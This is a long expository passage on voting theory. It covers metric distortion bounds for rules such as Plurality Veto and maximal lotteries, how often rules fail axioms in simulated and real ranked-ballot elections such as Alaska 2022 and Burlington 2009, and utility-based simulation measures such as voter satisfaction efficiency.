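Distortion measures how much better one rule's guarantee is than another's, whereas an axiom is either satisfied or violated. Like an axiom, it covers every profile. It also covers every set of distances consistent with the ballots, so nobody has to know where the voters stand or how many dimensions the space has. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) defend the model in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, arguing that a rule that does fairly well in all possible spaces at once is unlikely to behave unreasonably, even if none of those spaces describes the electorate well.

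### Two voters who disagree

Suppose one voter ranks a above b, another ranks b above a, and a deterministic rule elects a. Place a and b two units apart, with the voter who prefers b at b and the other voter halfway between a and b. The halfway voter is one unit from each option, so ranking a first is consistent with these distances. The voters' total distance is 1 + 2 = 3 to a and 1 + 0 = 1 to b. If the rule elects b, the mirror image gives the same ratio, so no deterministic rule has distortion below 3. A coin flip gives an expected total distance of 2 in both arrangements, which is twice the minimum. A lottery that favours one option does worse in one of them, so no rule, deterministic or randomized, has distortion below 2.

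With two options, majority rule picks one whose total distance from the voters is at most three times the other's. Suppose at least half the voters prefer w to y. Then we can pair each voter v who prefers y with a different voter u who prefers w. The distance from w to y is at most d(u, w) + d(u, y), which is at most 2d(u, y) because u is at least as close to w as to y. So d(v, w) is at most d(v, y) + 2d(u, y). Summing over all voters, w's total distance is at most three times y's. The same argument covers a Condorcet winner with any number of options, so the hard cases are profiles without one.

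### Chains of majorities

Plurality does badly by this measure. Suppose nine of ten options are at the same point and the tenth is two units away. Just over 10 percent of voters are halfway between and vote for the tenth option. The rest are at the same point as the nine and split their votes equally among them. The tenth option wins, although its total distance from voters is nearly 19 times that of any other option. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, notes that the distortion of both plurality and Borda grows at least in proportion to the number of options.

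Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5. For each rival, its winner either beats that rival directly or beats another option that does. Frank and Lederer (2024) prove in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* that a chain of k majorities gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2k, so two steps give at most 5. Cai and colleagues trace Copeland's rule to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull and point out that no deterministic rule older than the distortion framework does better.

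Guarantees weaken as the chain of votes gets longer. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) studies a group that votes on a series of proposals, each against the current winner. Suppose half the voters are at 0 on a line and half at 1, and the options appear at 0, 2, −2, 4 and −4. Each new option is exactly as far as the current winner from one half of the voters. If that half accepts it, one extra voter who is equally far from every option can give it a majority. After five options the winner is at −4, and its total distance from the voters is nearly nine times that of the option at 0. Requiring a supermajority for each change slows this drift but does not stop it.

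Ranked pairs and Schulze have the same weakness. The researchers who introduced metric distortion conjectured that ranked pairs would have a distortion of 3, but Kempe showed that for both rules distortion grows with the square root of the number of options, m. Each rule's winner w has a chain of majorities to every rival y, and every link is at least as large as the share of voters who prefer y to w. If at least a 1/√m share of voters prefers w to y, a version of the pairing argument keeps the ratio below 2√m. Otherwise every link is nearly unanimous, so a majority agrees with all of about √m/2 consecutive links, and the chain reduces to about 2√m majority steps. Kempe also constructed profiles in which the ratio grows at this rate. The growth matters with hundreds of options but hardly at all with five.

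### Plurality Veto

The best deterministic bound fell to 2 + √5, about 4.24, in 2019. In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah lowered it to 3 with a complicated rule called Plurality Matching. In 2022 Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee, *Plurality Veto*. Under the definition in *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026), each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, each removing one point from their least favorite option that still has points. The last option to run out of points wins.

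The 55-voter profile with five different winners shows the process. Here the groups take their turns from the largest to the smallest.

| Voters | Ranking | Points removed | Points left: A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 18, 12, 10, 9, 6 |
| 18 | A D E C B | 12 from B, 6 from C | 18, 0, 4, 9, 6 |
| 12 | B E D C A | 12 from A | 6, 0, 4, 9, 6 |
| 10 | C B E D A | 6 from A, 4 from D | 0, 0, 4, 5, 6 |
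| 9 | D C E B A | 6 from E, 3 from C | 0, 0, 1, 5, 0 |
| 4 | E B D C A | 1 from C, 3 from D | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| 2 | E C D B A | 2 from D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

D wins. To see why the winner costs at most three times the best option, match each voter u with the voter v whose first choice supplied the point that u removed. Call that first choice t. The winner w still had points when u took a turn, so u likes w at least as much as t. If o is the best option, then

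d(u, w) ≤ d(u, t) ≤ d(u, o) + d(o, v) + d(v, t) ≤ d(u, o) + 2d(v, o).

The last step holds because t is v's favourite, so t is no farther from v than o is. Every voter appears once as u and once as v, so adding up all the pairs gives three times the cost of o.

The winner depends on the order in which voters take their turns. If the groups go in reverse order, E wins. C wins if twelve of the A voters go first, followed by the groups of 12, 4 and 9, then the other six A voters, and finally the groups of 10 and 2. The proof covers all three winners, although C loses to D by 43 votes to 12. A distortion of 3 therefore does not determine whether to choose the Borda winner D or the Condorcet winner E, and it also allows C, which both of them beat easily.

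Plurality Matching excludes A and B, and Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, explains why using Moulin's 1981 proposal that any share of the voters should be able to block the same share of the options. Peters proves that Plurality Matching allows exactly the options that remain unblocked when each option is replaced by as many copies as it has first choices. The 37 voters who rank A last can block all 18 copies of A, and the 18 who rank B last can block all 12 copies of B. The rule can therefore be justified without relying on distances, because it protects minorities against options they detest.

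Kizilkaya and Kempe later removed the dependence on order with *Simultaneous Veto*, in which all voters reduce scores at once and at the same speed. Frank and Lederer report that it violates unanimity. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) describes a version that satisfies unanimity because its winner is always some voter's first choice. But this also means that neither veto rule can elect a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if it is the Condorcet winner.

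Plurality Veto needs only a first choice and one veto from each voter, but each voter must wait for the earlier vetoes. Chen and colleagues shorten the process by running Plurality Veto within groups of voters and then among the groups' winners. With r rounds of voting, their rule has distortion at most 2r − 1, so three rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 5.

### Rules that use chance

*Random Dictatorship* draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. Its distortion is 3 − 2/n with n voters. The proof uses the same inequality as for Plurality Veto, but averages it over all pairs of voters instead of over one matching.

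For years nobody found a rule whose distortion stayed below 3 in large electorates, partly because most rules use so little information. Frank and Lederer list the best possible distortion for each kind of information. The table updates their figures for full rankings.

| Information the rule uses | Best without chance | Best with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
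| Vote counts in one-to-one contests | between 3 and 4.24 | 3 |
| Only the winner of each one-to-one contest | 5 | 4 |
| First choices only | no fixed bound | 3 |

Two kinds of profile show why neither first choices nor one-to-one contests are enough on their own. In the first, a bare majority prefers a to b, and the voters are placed as in the two-voter example. Electing the majority winner gives a total distance three times the optimum, while Random Dictatorship gives about twice the optimum. In the second, each of many voters has a different favourite, which is one unit from that voter and three units from every other voter. Options a and b come next on every ballot. Option a is one unit from every voter. A bare majority prefers b, which is one unit from them and three from the rest. Random Dictatorship now gives a total distance nearly three times the optimum, while electing b, the Condorcet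 winner, gives about twice the optimum.

So a mixture of the two approaches can beat both. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu used such a mixture in 2024 to reach a distortion of 2.753. In August 2026, Ye and Frank's *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* independently reached exactly 2.5 with a simpler mixture. With probability one half, their rule draws the winner in proportion to each option's average score during Simultaneous Veto. Otherwise it draws from a maximal lottery.

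### Lotteries that come from a game

A *maximal lottery* is a lottery over the options that is an optimal strategy in a two-player game Germain Kreweras described in 1965. Each player names an option, possibly at random, and a randomly drawn voter picks between them. An option drawn from a maximal lottery has at least an even chance against any option the opponent names. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always elects it.

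If there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery divides the probability among several options. In the nine-voter election where maximin elects A, A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2 and C beats A 5–4. The maximal lottery elects A with probability 5/9, C with 3/9 and B with 1/9. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. No option has a positive expected margin against this lottery. For example, A beats B by three votes and loses to C by one, but the lottery elects C three times as often as B, so A's expected margin is zero.

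A *stable k-lottery* is an optimal strategy for the defender in a two-player game. The defender draws k options independently from a lottery, the attacker names one, possibly at random, and a random voter picks a favourite among all k + 1. The attacker wins if the voter picks theirs. If the defender knew the attacker's lottery, they could copy it, giving every option the same chance and the attacker a 1/(k + 1) probability of winning. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the defender can do equally well without knowing it. The group elects a single option drawn from the defender's lottery. With k = 1, this is a maximal lottery. As k grows, only voters who rank the attacker's option near the top are likely to pick it, so the lottery approaches Random Dictatorship. Cai and colleagues show that the distortion is 3 at both extremes but only 7/3, about 2.33, for k = 2 and k = 3.

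Cai and colleagues' best rule generalizes the stable k-lottery. Let r be the probability that a given voter prefers the attacker's option to a single draw from the lottery. In the stable k-lottery, the attacker wins that voter with probability rᵏ. The new rule replaces rᵏ with a function chosen to minimize distortion, which lowers it to 2.1248. Shah had earlier made k random and obtained a bound of 2.1441, which later fell to about 2.136. The lower bound has been 2.11264 since 2022. In November 2026, Fujii and colleagues still listed 2.1248 and 2.11264 as the best bounds, leaving a gap of about 0.012. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also showed that rules that replace rᵏ in this way cannot get below about 2.1246, so closing the gap will take a different kind of rule or a better lower bound.

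### When preferences are not distances

Without the triangle inequality, the guarantees are much weaker. In the *utilitarian* model, each of n voters divides one unit of utility among m options in any way that fits their ranking. The distortion is the best option's total utility divided by the winner's. The best deterministic rules have a distortion of order m², and plurality is one of them. Its winner is the first choice of at least n/m voters, each of whom gives it at least 1/m, so its total is at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n. With ten options, the plurality winner therefore has at least a hundredth of the best total. The best rules that use chance have a distortion of order √m.

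Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) show in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* that the best rules in one model do badly in the other. Suppose 49 voters rank Y X Z, 49 rank Z X Y, one ranks X Y Z and one ranks X Z Y. Under Plurality Veto, the supporters of Y and Z eliminate each other's favourites and X wins. If voters care only about their first choice, X has a total utility of 2 and Y has 49, and the ratio gets worse as the two large groups grow. In the metric model, X's total distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best option, because Y and Z are also far from about half the voters.

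It is hard to tell which model applies. Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that people also vote for candidates because they trust them or because family and friends support them, and such preferences need not behave like distances. As a safeguard, they propose two modified rules, one deterministic and one randomized. Both keep metric distortion below a constant and have utilitarian distortion at or near the best possible order.

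### How much the guarantee is worth

The worst case may be rare. Frank and Lederer drew 1,000 profiles for each combination of 14 statistical models, three numbers of options and a range of electorate sizes. They calculated the distortion of five rules on each profile, using the least favourable distances consistent with the rankings. The averages were mostly between 2 and 2.5. Two versions of the maximal lottery, with worst cases of 3 and 4, were almost indistinguishable. Data on the most popular songs in different countries gave similar results, except that Random Dictatorship was often clearly worse than the other rules. Frank and Lederer also prove that every reasonable rule has distortion near 2 in large electorates when voters choose their rankings uniformly at random. But all five rules involve chance and have a worst case of 4 or less, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice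 between rules such as plurality and Copeland is unimportant. Simulations that assign actual utilities to voters can compare such rules directly.

Total distance is also only one thing a group might care about. It puts all voters on a common scale and allows large gains for a minority to outweigh small losses for a majority. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy partly addressed this in 2018 by proving that a rule with distortion D for the total has distortion at most D + 2 for a wide class of other measures, including the distance of the worst-off voter. For Plurality Veto, that bound is 5. The guarantees also assume honest ballots. Random Dictatorship is strategyproof, but most of the other rules here are not.

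Lotteries raise a problem of legitimacy even with two options. If a bare majority prefers a to b, the voters' total distance from a can be three times their total distance from b, so a rule that elects a with probability p can have an expected ratio of 1 + 2p. To guarantee 2.1248, p must be at most about 0.56, so the rule has to give the less popular option at least about a 44 percent chance in a near tie. Even when 60 percent prefer a, a stable 2-lottery elects b one time in five, and a is certain to win only with at least two thirds of the vote. Anyone who accepts May's axioms for two options has to reject these rules and cannot guarantee a ratio below 3.

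A guarantee that holds only on average also does little for a group that votes once and gets a bad draw. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) reduces the role of chance. It shows that average distortion still stays below 3 when the winner is drawn uniformly at random from a short list that a fixed procedure compiles from the ballots. Such a draw is easier to explain and check than one with finely tuned probabilities.

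Frank and Lederer think that rules designed to minimize distortion have few other advantages. They prefer maximal lotteries, which have a long history, elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and did only slightly worse than the specialized rules in most of their experiments. A group that wants a deterministic rule faces a similar choice between Plurality Veto, which has a distortion of 3 but can pass over a Condorcet winner, and Copeland, which has a distortion of 5 but always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

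## How often rules fail in simulated elections and on recorded ballots

A worst-case guarantee holds on every profile, including many that no group will ever produce. A *violation rate* is the share of profiles on which a rule breaks an axiom. Estimating it requires a source of profiles and a test for the violation, and both choices can change the result a hundredfold.

### Where the profiles come from

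If a model gives every profile a probability, a rule's violation rate is the total probability of the profiles on which it fails. Listing all the profiles is usually impossible, so researchers draw some at random and count the failures. Most of the error in the estimate comes from the model rather than from sampling. With 10,000 draws and a true rate of 1 percent, sampling typically puts the estimate off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

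Under *impartial culture*, each voter independently draws a ranking uniformly at random. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of totals for the number of voters holding each ranking is equally likely. With two voters and two options, impartial culture gives a split vote probability 1/2 and each unanimous outcome probability 1/4, while impartial anonymous culture gives all three outcomes probability 1/3. In a large electorate, almost every one-to-one contest under impartial culture is a near tie. With 10,000 voters, a typical margin is about 100 votes. Impartial anonymous culture produces more lopsided electorates. In a *spatial model*, voters prefer nearer options, as in metric distortion, but the model also specifies how likely each arrangement of voters and options is.

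Estimates of how often majority cycles occur depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated 10,000 elections for each combination of model, electorate size and number of options. With three options and 10,000 voters, the majorities formed a cycle in 9.2 percent of elections under impartial culture and 6.3 percent under impartial anonymous culture. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2013) used a spatial model fitted to real ballots and found a rate of about 0.09 percent in large electorates. They had earlier compared twelve models with real ballots and surveys, and a spatial model matched the data far more closely than the rest.

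Results also vary between spatial models. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, estimated how often IRV, in three-candidate elections, elects the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters. Most of their estimates were between 0 and 5 percent, but some models with extremely polarized voters gave rates above 20 percent.

### What counts as a violation

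A researcher can test Condorcet-consistency with one profile and its winner, but testing monotonicity, participation, reinforcement or IIA requires comparing results on different profiles. Bardier (2025), in *The probability of satisfying axioms*, calls the first kind of axiom punctual and the second relational. The failure rate for a relational axiom depends on how widely the researcher searches for a second profile that exposes the failure.

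Pandit and Cutrone count a profile as an IIA violation if they can find any other profile that breaks the axiom when compared with it. Plurality fails this test on every profile. If A finishes ahead of B, moving C to the top of every ballot that ranks A above B doesn't change any voter's ranking of A and B. But A then has no first choices and cannot finish ahead. IRV also fails on every profile. With three options, 10,000 voters and impartial anonymous culture, Borda fails on 84 percent of profiles and ranked pairs on 76 percent, the lowest rate among the rules that always return a ranking. With four options, even ranked pairs fails on 99 percent.

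Ranking each pair of options by majority vote never violates IIA, and Pandit and Cutrone find that it breaks Arrow's conditions least often. But it fails to produce a consistent ranking in 6 percent of elections with three options and 67 percent with six, so a group that needs a full ranking every time cannot rely on it.

Plassmann and Tideman test a narrower condition related to IIA, that the winner stays the same when one losing candidate withdraws. IRV violates it in about 0.4 percent of large three-candidate elections. This condition is more useful than IIA for choosing a rule because candidates do withdraw, whereas IIA also covers rearranging thousands of ballots to move a third option, which doesn't happen in practice.

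How often a rule violates reinforcement also depends on the test. Plassmann and Tideman drew two separate electorates and checked whether a candidate who won both lost when they were combined. Under IRV this happened in 0.02 percent of large elections. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, ask whether a single electorate can be divided in two so that a losing candidate wins both parts, and find IRV highly susceptible. In a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate, three candidates had 5,653, 5,535 and 5,521 first choices, and for each of the two losers, the ballots could be divided into two groups with that candidate winning both. These groups need not correspond to districts or any other real division, so such a loser has a weaker complaint than one who carried every district.

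### Sixteen million elections with three candidates

Plassmann and Tideman placed three candidates on a plane and spread voters around a center in a bell-shaped distribution. The lines equidistant from each pair of candidates divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking, and the proportion of voters in a sector is the expected share of ballots with that ranking. They set the distances and angles to match real elections and added random variation because real ballots vary more than independent draws would. They then simulated a million elections at each of 16 electorate sizes, from 10 voters to 1,000,001, and applied 14 rules to each election. The table gives some of the resulting rates in percent.

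| Rule | Misses the Condorcet winner, 11 voters | Same, 1,000,001 voters | Winner changes if a loser withdraws, 11 voters | Same, 1,000,001 voters | Monotonicity failure, 101 voters | No-show paradox, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9.87 | 4.48 | 12.66 | 4.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | 6.17 | 2.57 | 8.96 | 2.66 | 0 | 0 |
| IRV | 1.47 | 0.31 | 4.26 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Copeland | 0 | 0 | 2.79 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.62 |
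| Black | 0 | 0 | 2.79 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Kemeny | 0 | 0 | 2.79 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns count elections in which some group of voters could trigger the failure by changing their ballots or staying home. Kemeny's zeros also apply to maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze, which choose the same winner as Kemeny here. The Condorcet-consistent rules have the same withdrawal failure rates because, with an odd number of voters, these failures come from majority cycles. In a cycle, whichever candidate wins would lose to one of the other two if the third withdrew.

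In large electorates, Borda misses the Condorcet winner about eight times as often as IRV, although IRV satisfies far fewer axioms. Borda can also reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first, but this happened in at most about 1 in 2,000 large elections. With 11 voters, it happened in 2 percent of elections.

Failure rates are higher under other models, but the rules rank in the same order. Under impartial anonymous culture with a large electorate, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 11.9 percent of the elections that have one, and Borda fails in 8.9 percent. Plurality also does worse than Borda under impartial culture. The ranking of the rules is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

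Plassmann and Tideman prefer Black's rule overall, mainly because it seldom ends in a tie. With ten voters, Black's rule ties in 6 percent of elections and Kemeny in 21 percent. This advantage is a good reason for a small committee to use Black's rule, but it disappears in a large electorate. They had not been able to fit the model to more than three candidates, and a rule can satisfy different axioms when there are four.

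### Why close three-way races matter for IRV

Plassmann and Tideman also counted the monotonicity failures that a single voter could cause by raising the winner. For IRV the rate is 0.89 percent with 21 voters and 0.01 percent with 1,001, because one ballot rarely changes the order of elimination in a large electorate. When groups of any size can raise the winner, the rate falls only from 2.0 percent with 21 voters to 0.9 percent with 101, the largest electorate they could test this way. Using the single-voter figure for a city election would greatly understate the problem.

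The closeness of the race also affects the failure rate. Suppose W wins a three-candidate race by beating X in the final after the count eliminates Y. Extra support can hurt W only if it comes from X's voters and pushes X below Y, so that W faces Y in the final and loses. W must also remain short of a majority of first choices, or the count would end at once. X and Y together then have more than half of the first choices, and Y has more than X, so Y has more than a quarter. This failure cannot happen if the third-placed candidate has less than a quarter of the first choices. Models that often produce three evenly matched candidates therefore give higher rates than models with two strong candidates and a weak third.

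### Recorded ballots

In the last few years, researchers have collected ranked ballots from thousands of real votes. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counts how often one option beats all the others.

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
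| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The two American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The head-to-head margins in a 2022 Oakland school board election were 557, 299 and 46 votes.

The online polls are a better guide for clubs and committees than for governments. Polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 voters. With so few voters, an exact tie in one head-to-head contest often leaves no option that beats every other. A large public electorate can mostly ignore the differences between Condorcet-consistent rules, but a committee choosing among nine proposals should expect to need its rule's method for resolving cycles and ties.

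*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) looked for failures of IRV in 182 elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. A program altered ballots to change the order of elimination and checked whether the winner changed paradoxically. No complete test exists for monotonicity or no-show failures when some voters rank only some of the candidates, so the program may have missed a few. Apart from winners who lacked a majority of all the ballots cast, it found failures in only eight elections. The table compares these failure rates with those that Fox and Bruyns calculated for Borda on 421 American elections, using a version in which unranked candidates share the remaining points equally.

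| Failure | IRV, 182 elections | Borda, 421 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the Condorcet winner | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Winner changes if some losers withdraw | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Some voters would gain by ranking a compromise first | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| Some voters would gain by ranking fewer candidates or staying home | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| Raising the winner makes it lose | 1.6% | impossible |
| Lowering a loser makes it win | 1.1% | impossible |

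The difference between the samples favours Borda, because more than half of Fox and Bruyns's elections had a candidate with a majority of first choices, and few rules fail in those. IRV still does better in the first four rows. The third and fourth rows count opportunities but don't measure whether voters would notice them.

The IRV rates are based on very few failures. IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 2 of 181 elections, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 percent. In a larger sample of 1,079 Scottish council elections, the same program found 21, or about 2 percent, in which raising a winner on some ballots would have made that candidate lose their seat. Those elections fill several seats at once by the single transferable vote, so the figure does not directly apply to single-winner IRV.

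### Alaska, August 2022

The August 2022 special election for Alaska's only US House seat, the state's first use of IRV, produced several axiom failures. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates.

| First choice | Ballots | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,787 | Begich 47,407; Palin 4,647; none 23,733 |
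| Palin | 58,974 | Begich 34,078; Peltola 3,659; none 21,237 |
| Begich | 53,810 | Palin 27,070; Peltola 15,478; none 11,262 |

The count eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,265 to 86,044. But Begich was the Condorcet winner. The same ballots put him ahead of Palin by 101,217 to 63,621 and ahead of Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446, a margin of 8,442. It follows that:

- If Palin had withdrawn, Begich would have won by those 8,442 votes.
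- If between 5,165 and 8,441 of the voters who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first instead, Peltola would have lost. Palin would have gone out before Begich, and Begich would have won the final.
- If between 5,165 and 8,441 of the voters with the ranking Palin, Begich, Peltola had stayed home, Begich would have won, and they would have got their second choice instead of their last.
- If 2,583 of those same voters had ranked Begich first, he would also have won.

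The voters with the clearest complaint are the 34,078 who ranked Palin first and Begich second. Their first choices kept Palin in the race and eliminated Begich, who could have beaten Peltola. The harm was limited, because Peltola had the most first choices, beat Palin head-to-head, and lost to Begich by only 52.5 percent to 47.5. The seat was also up for election again in November, when the same three candidates and a minor fourth ran. Peltola was the Condorcet winner in that election, and none of these failures recurred.

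The monotonicity failure is harder to assess because it concerns ballots that nobody cast. Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters could ever exploit such a failure deliberately. Fox and Bruyns reply that ordinary campaigning could cause one by accident. If 6,000 people who had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second had decided in the final week to rank only Palin, Peltola would have won because she lost their support, and the recorded ballots would look exactly as they do.

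The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, followed the same pattern. With three candidates left, Kurt Wright had 3,297 first choices, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But head-to-head, Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. The 1,513 voters who preferred Wright, then Montroll, then Kiss got their last choice of the three. If 750 Wright supporters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, Kiss would have lost. In both elections the third-placed candidate had about 29 percent of the first choices, above the threshold of a quarter. Burlington later repealed IRV.

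### Measuring the size of a violation

In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) replace pass or fail with a score from 0 to 1 for each profile. For IIA, they remove each option in turn, apply the rule again, and count the swaps of adjacent options needed to turn the new ranking into the old one without that option. The score is 1 minus the ratio of total swaps to the largest possible total. In a five-candidate Scottish election in Renfrewshire, where the largest possible total is 30, the total was 2 swaps for Borda (a score of 0.93), 6 for plurality (0.80) and 8 for the single transferable vote (0.73).

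The second score extends unanimity. It is based on α, the smallest share of voters who agree with the collective order on any pair of options. The score is α/(1−α) if α is below one half, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 only if the rule reverses a unanimous preference. The score separates mild violations from serious ones, as in the 55-voter profile with five different winners. Plurality places C above D, although only 12 voters agree, so it scores 12/43, or 0.28. Borda's least supported decision is to place D above E, which 27 voters favour and 28 oppose, so it scores 27/28, or 0.96. The ranking E D C B A respects every majority and scores 1.

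In 1,070 Scottish elections, Borda most often had the highest value on both scores. This is limited evidence for Borda, because Sana and colleagues compared it only with plurality, the single transferable vote and two rules that give equal points to a ballot's top two or top three. None of these is Condorcet-consistent, and the second score rewards agreement with majorities. Sana and colleagues give a procedure that achieves the best possible second score on every profile. It deletes the smallest majorities until no cycle is left, then ranks the options by the remaining majorities. They have no such procedure for the first score, which depends on how a rule behaves after each removal. They caution that a stable, majoritarian result isn't always desirable. An elected council, for example, may need to give seats to minorities.

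Bardier's measure combines several axioms. Suppose a rule always satisfies the first of three axioms, satisfies the second in 80 percent of elections and the third in 40 percent, and satisfies all three in 35 percent. Then it satisfies only the first two in 45 percent of elections, only the first and third in 5 percent, and only the first in 15 percent. Bardier's measure counts each election once, under the full combination of axioms the rule satisfies in it, which avoids the double counting in simple checklists such as Nurmi's. The people choosing the rule give each combination a value, which can differ from the sum of the values of its individual axioms. The result still depends on their judgment about these values and on the model used to calculate the probabilities.

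### What recorded ballots leave out

The voters in these data sets cast their ballots under IRV or the single transferable vote, and some might have ranked the candidates differently under Borda. Fox and Bruyns think strategic voting would have little effect on how often a rule fails to elect a majority or Condorcet winner. That is plausible for elections with a clear winner but less so for close ones, where most of the failures occur.

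Incomplete ballots are a bigger difficulty. Graham-Squire and McCune treat unranked candidates as tied for last place. McCune and Wilson (2026) also fill in ballots that name only one candidate, in proportion to the rankings on fuller ballots. The choice hardly matters for Alaska. About 70 percent of the 21,237 people who ranked only Palin would have had to prefer Peltola to Begich to overturn Begich's lead. Of the Palin voters who did name a second choice, 10 percent chose Peltola.

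With Borda, the winner can depend on how incomplete ballots are scored. In a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance had 52 percent of the first choices. Vance wins if ranked candidates get their full points and unranked ones get none, but Louis Flora wins if unranked candidates share the leftover points. Voters could gain by ranking fewer candidates in 47 percent of the 421 elections under the first method and 22 percent under the second.

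Under IRV, a ballot drops out of the count once all the candidates ranked on it are eliminated, so the winner can end up with less than half of all the ballots cast. This happened in 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, including 57 of the 72 where the rules prevented voters from ranking every candidate and 38 of the other 110. The lowest share was 24 percent, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Letting voters rank more candidates would probably help, but some voters have no preference among the candidates they leave unranked, so the winner may lack a majority under any rule.

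Failure rates also don't measure how much a failure would matter. Maine uses IRV to allocate its presidential electors, and Graham-Squire and McCune point out that a failure there would matter far more than one in a city council election. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal would reject any rule that can elect a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest, or that violates monotonicity, however rarely this happens. Its monotonicity violations alone would lead him to reject IRV. Plassmann and Tideman think a sufficiently rare paradox is a weak objection even when it is severe. They consider IRV a better choice than plurality or Borda for a large three-candidate election, though still slightly worse than a Condorcet-consistent rule.

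## Simulations of how well the winner serves voters

Simulations can measure how much voters lose when a rule misses the best option, which failure rates do not show. The researcher gives every voter a *utility* for each option, a number for how much that voter would benefit if it won, and checks how much utility voters get from the winner.

### Regret and efficiency

The *Bayesian regret* of a voting rule is the best option's average utility per voter minus the winner's, averaged over many simulated elections. Its units are arbitrary, so researchers often convert it into *voter satisfaction efficiency* (VSE), also called social utility efficiency:

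VSE = 1 − (regret of the rule ÷ regret of picking a winner at random)

Suppose the best option gives voters an average utility of 0.60, a random option 0.50 and the elected option 0.58. The rule's regret is 0.02 and the random option's is 0.10, so the VSE is 80 percent. A rule that always elects the best option scores 100 percent.

The random baseline makes VSE hard to compare across studies. If some very weak options enter and pull the random average down to 0.40, the same winner scores 90 percent. VSE percentages are safe for comparing rules on the same elections. Some researchers instead report the share of elections in which the best option wins, which counts the 0.58 winner simply as a failure.

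### One simulated election

The program first draws positions for voters and options. On a line from 0 to 100, it might draw options A at 20, B at 50 and C at 80, and nine voters at 10, 15, 30, 32, 45, 60, 70, 85 and 90. It then calculates each voter's utility for each option, which in this example is the negative of the distance between them. B has the highest average utility, −24.8, compared with −31.9 for A and −34.8 for C.

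The program then turns utilities into ballots and counts them. If everyone votes sincerely, plurality gives A four votes, C three and B two. IRV eliminates B and elects A by 5 to 4. Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule elect B. A random pick would average −30.5, so in this election B scores 100 percent and A, which is worse than a random pick, scores about −25 percent.

To produce strategic ballots, the program usually also simulates a poll. If C's three supporters learn from it that C would lose to A and vote for B instead, B wins under plurality and the average voter is better off. The program repeats the whole simulation thousands of times and averages the utilities before computing the VSE.

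### Random utilities and spatial models

In the late 1970s Robert Weber drew every utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. *Election Simulator 3000*, a software library that reproduces his results, gives plurality a VSE of 75 percent and Borda 87 percent with three options, and 70 and 89 percent with four. With two options every rule amounts to majority vote, which reaches only 82 percent because ballots do not show how much each voter cares. In a large electorate, majority vote's VSE equals the average size of a voter's utility gap between the two options, divided by the root mean square of that gap. For uniform draws this is (1/3) ÷ (1/√6), or about 0.816.

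*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) describes the simulations that followed. Robert Bordley allowed voters' utilities to be correlated in 1983, and Samuel Merrill added a spatial model in 1984. In Merrill's results, the rules ranked, roughly from worst to best, as plurality, two-round runoff, IRV, approval, Black and Borda.

### Simulations by people who campaign for a rule

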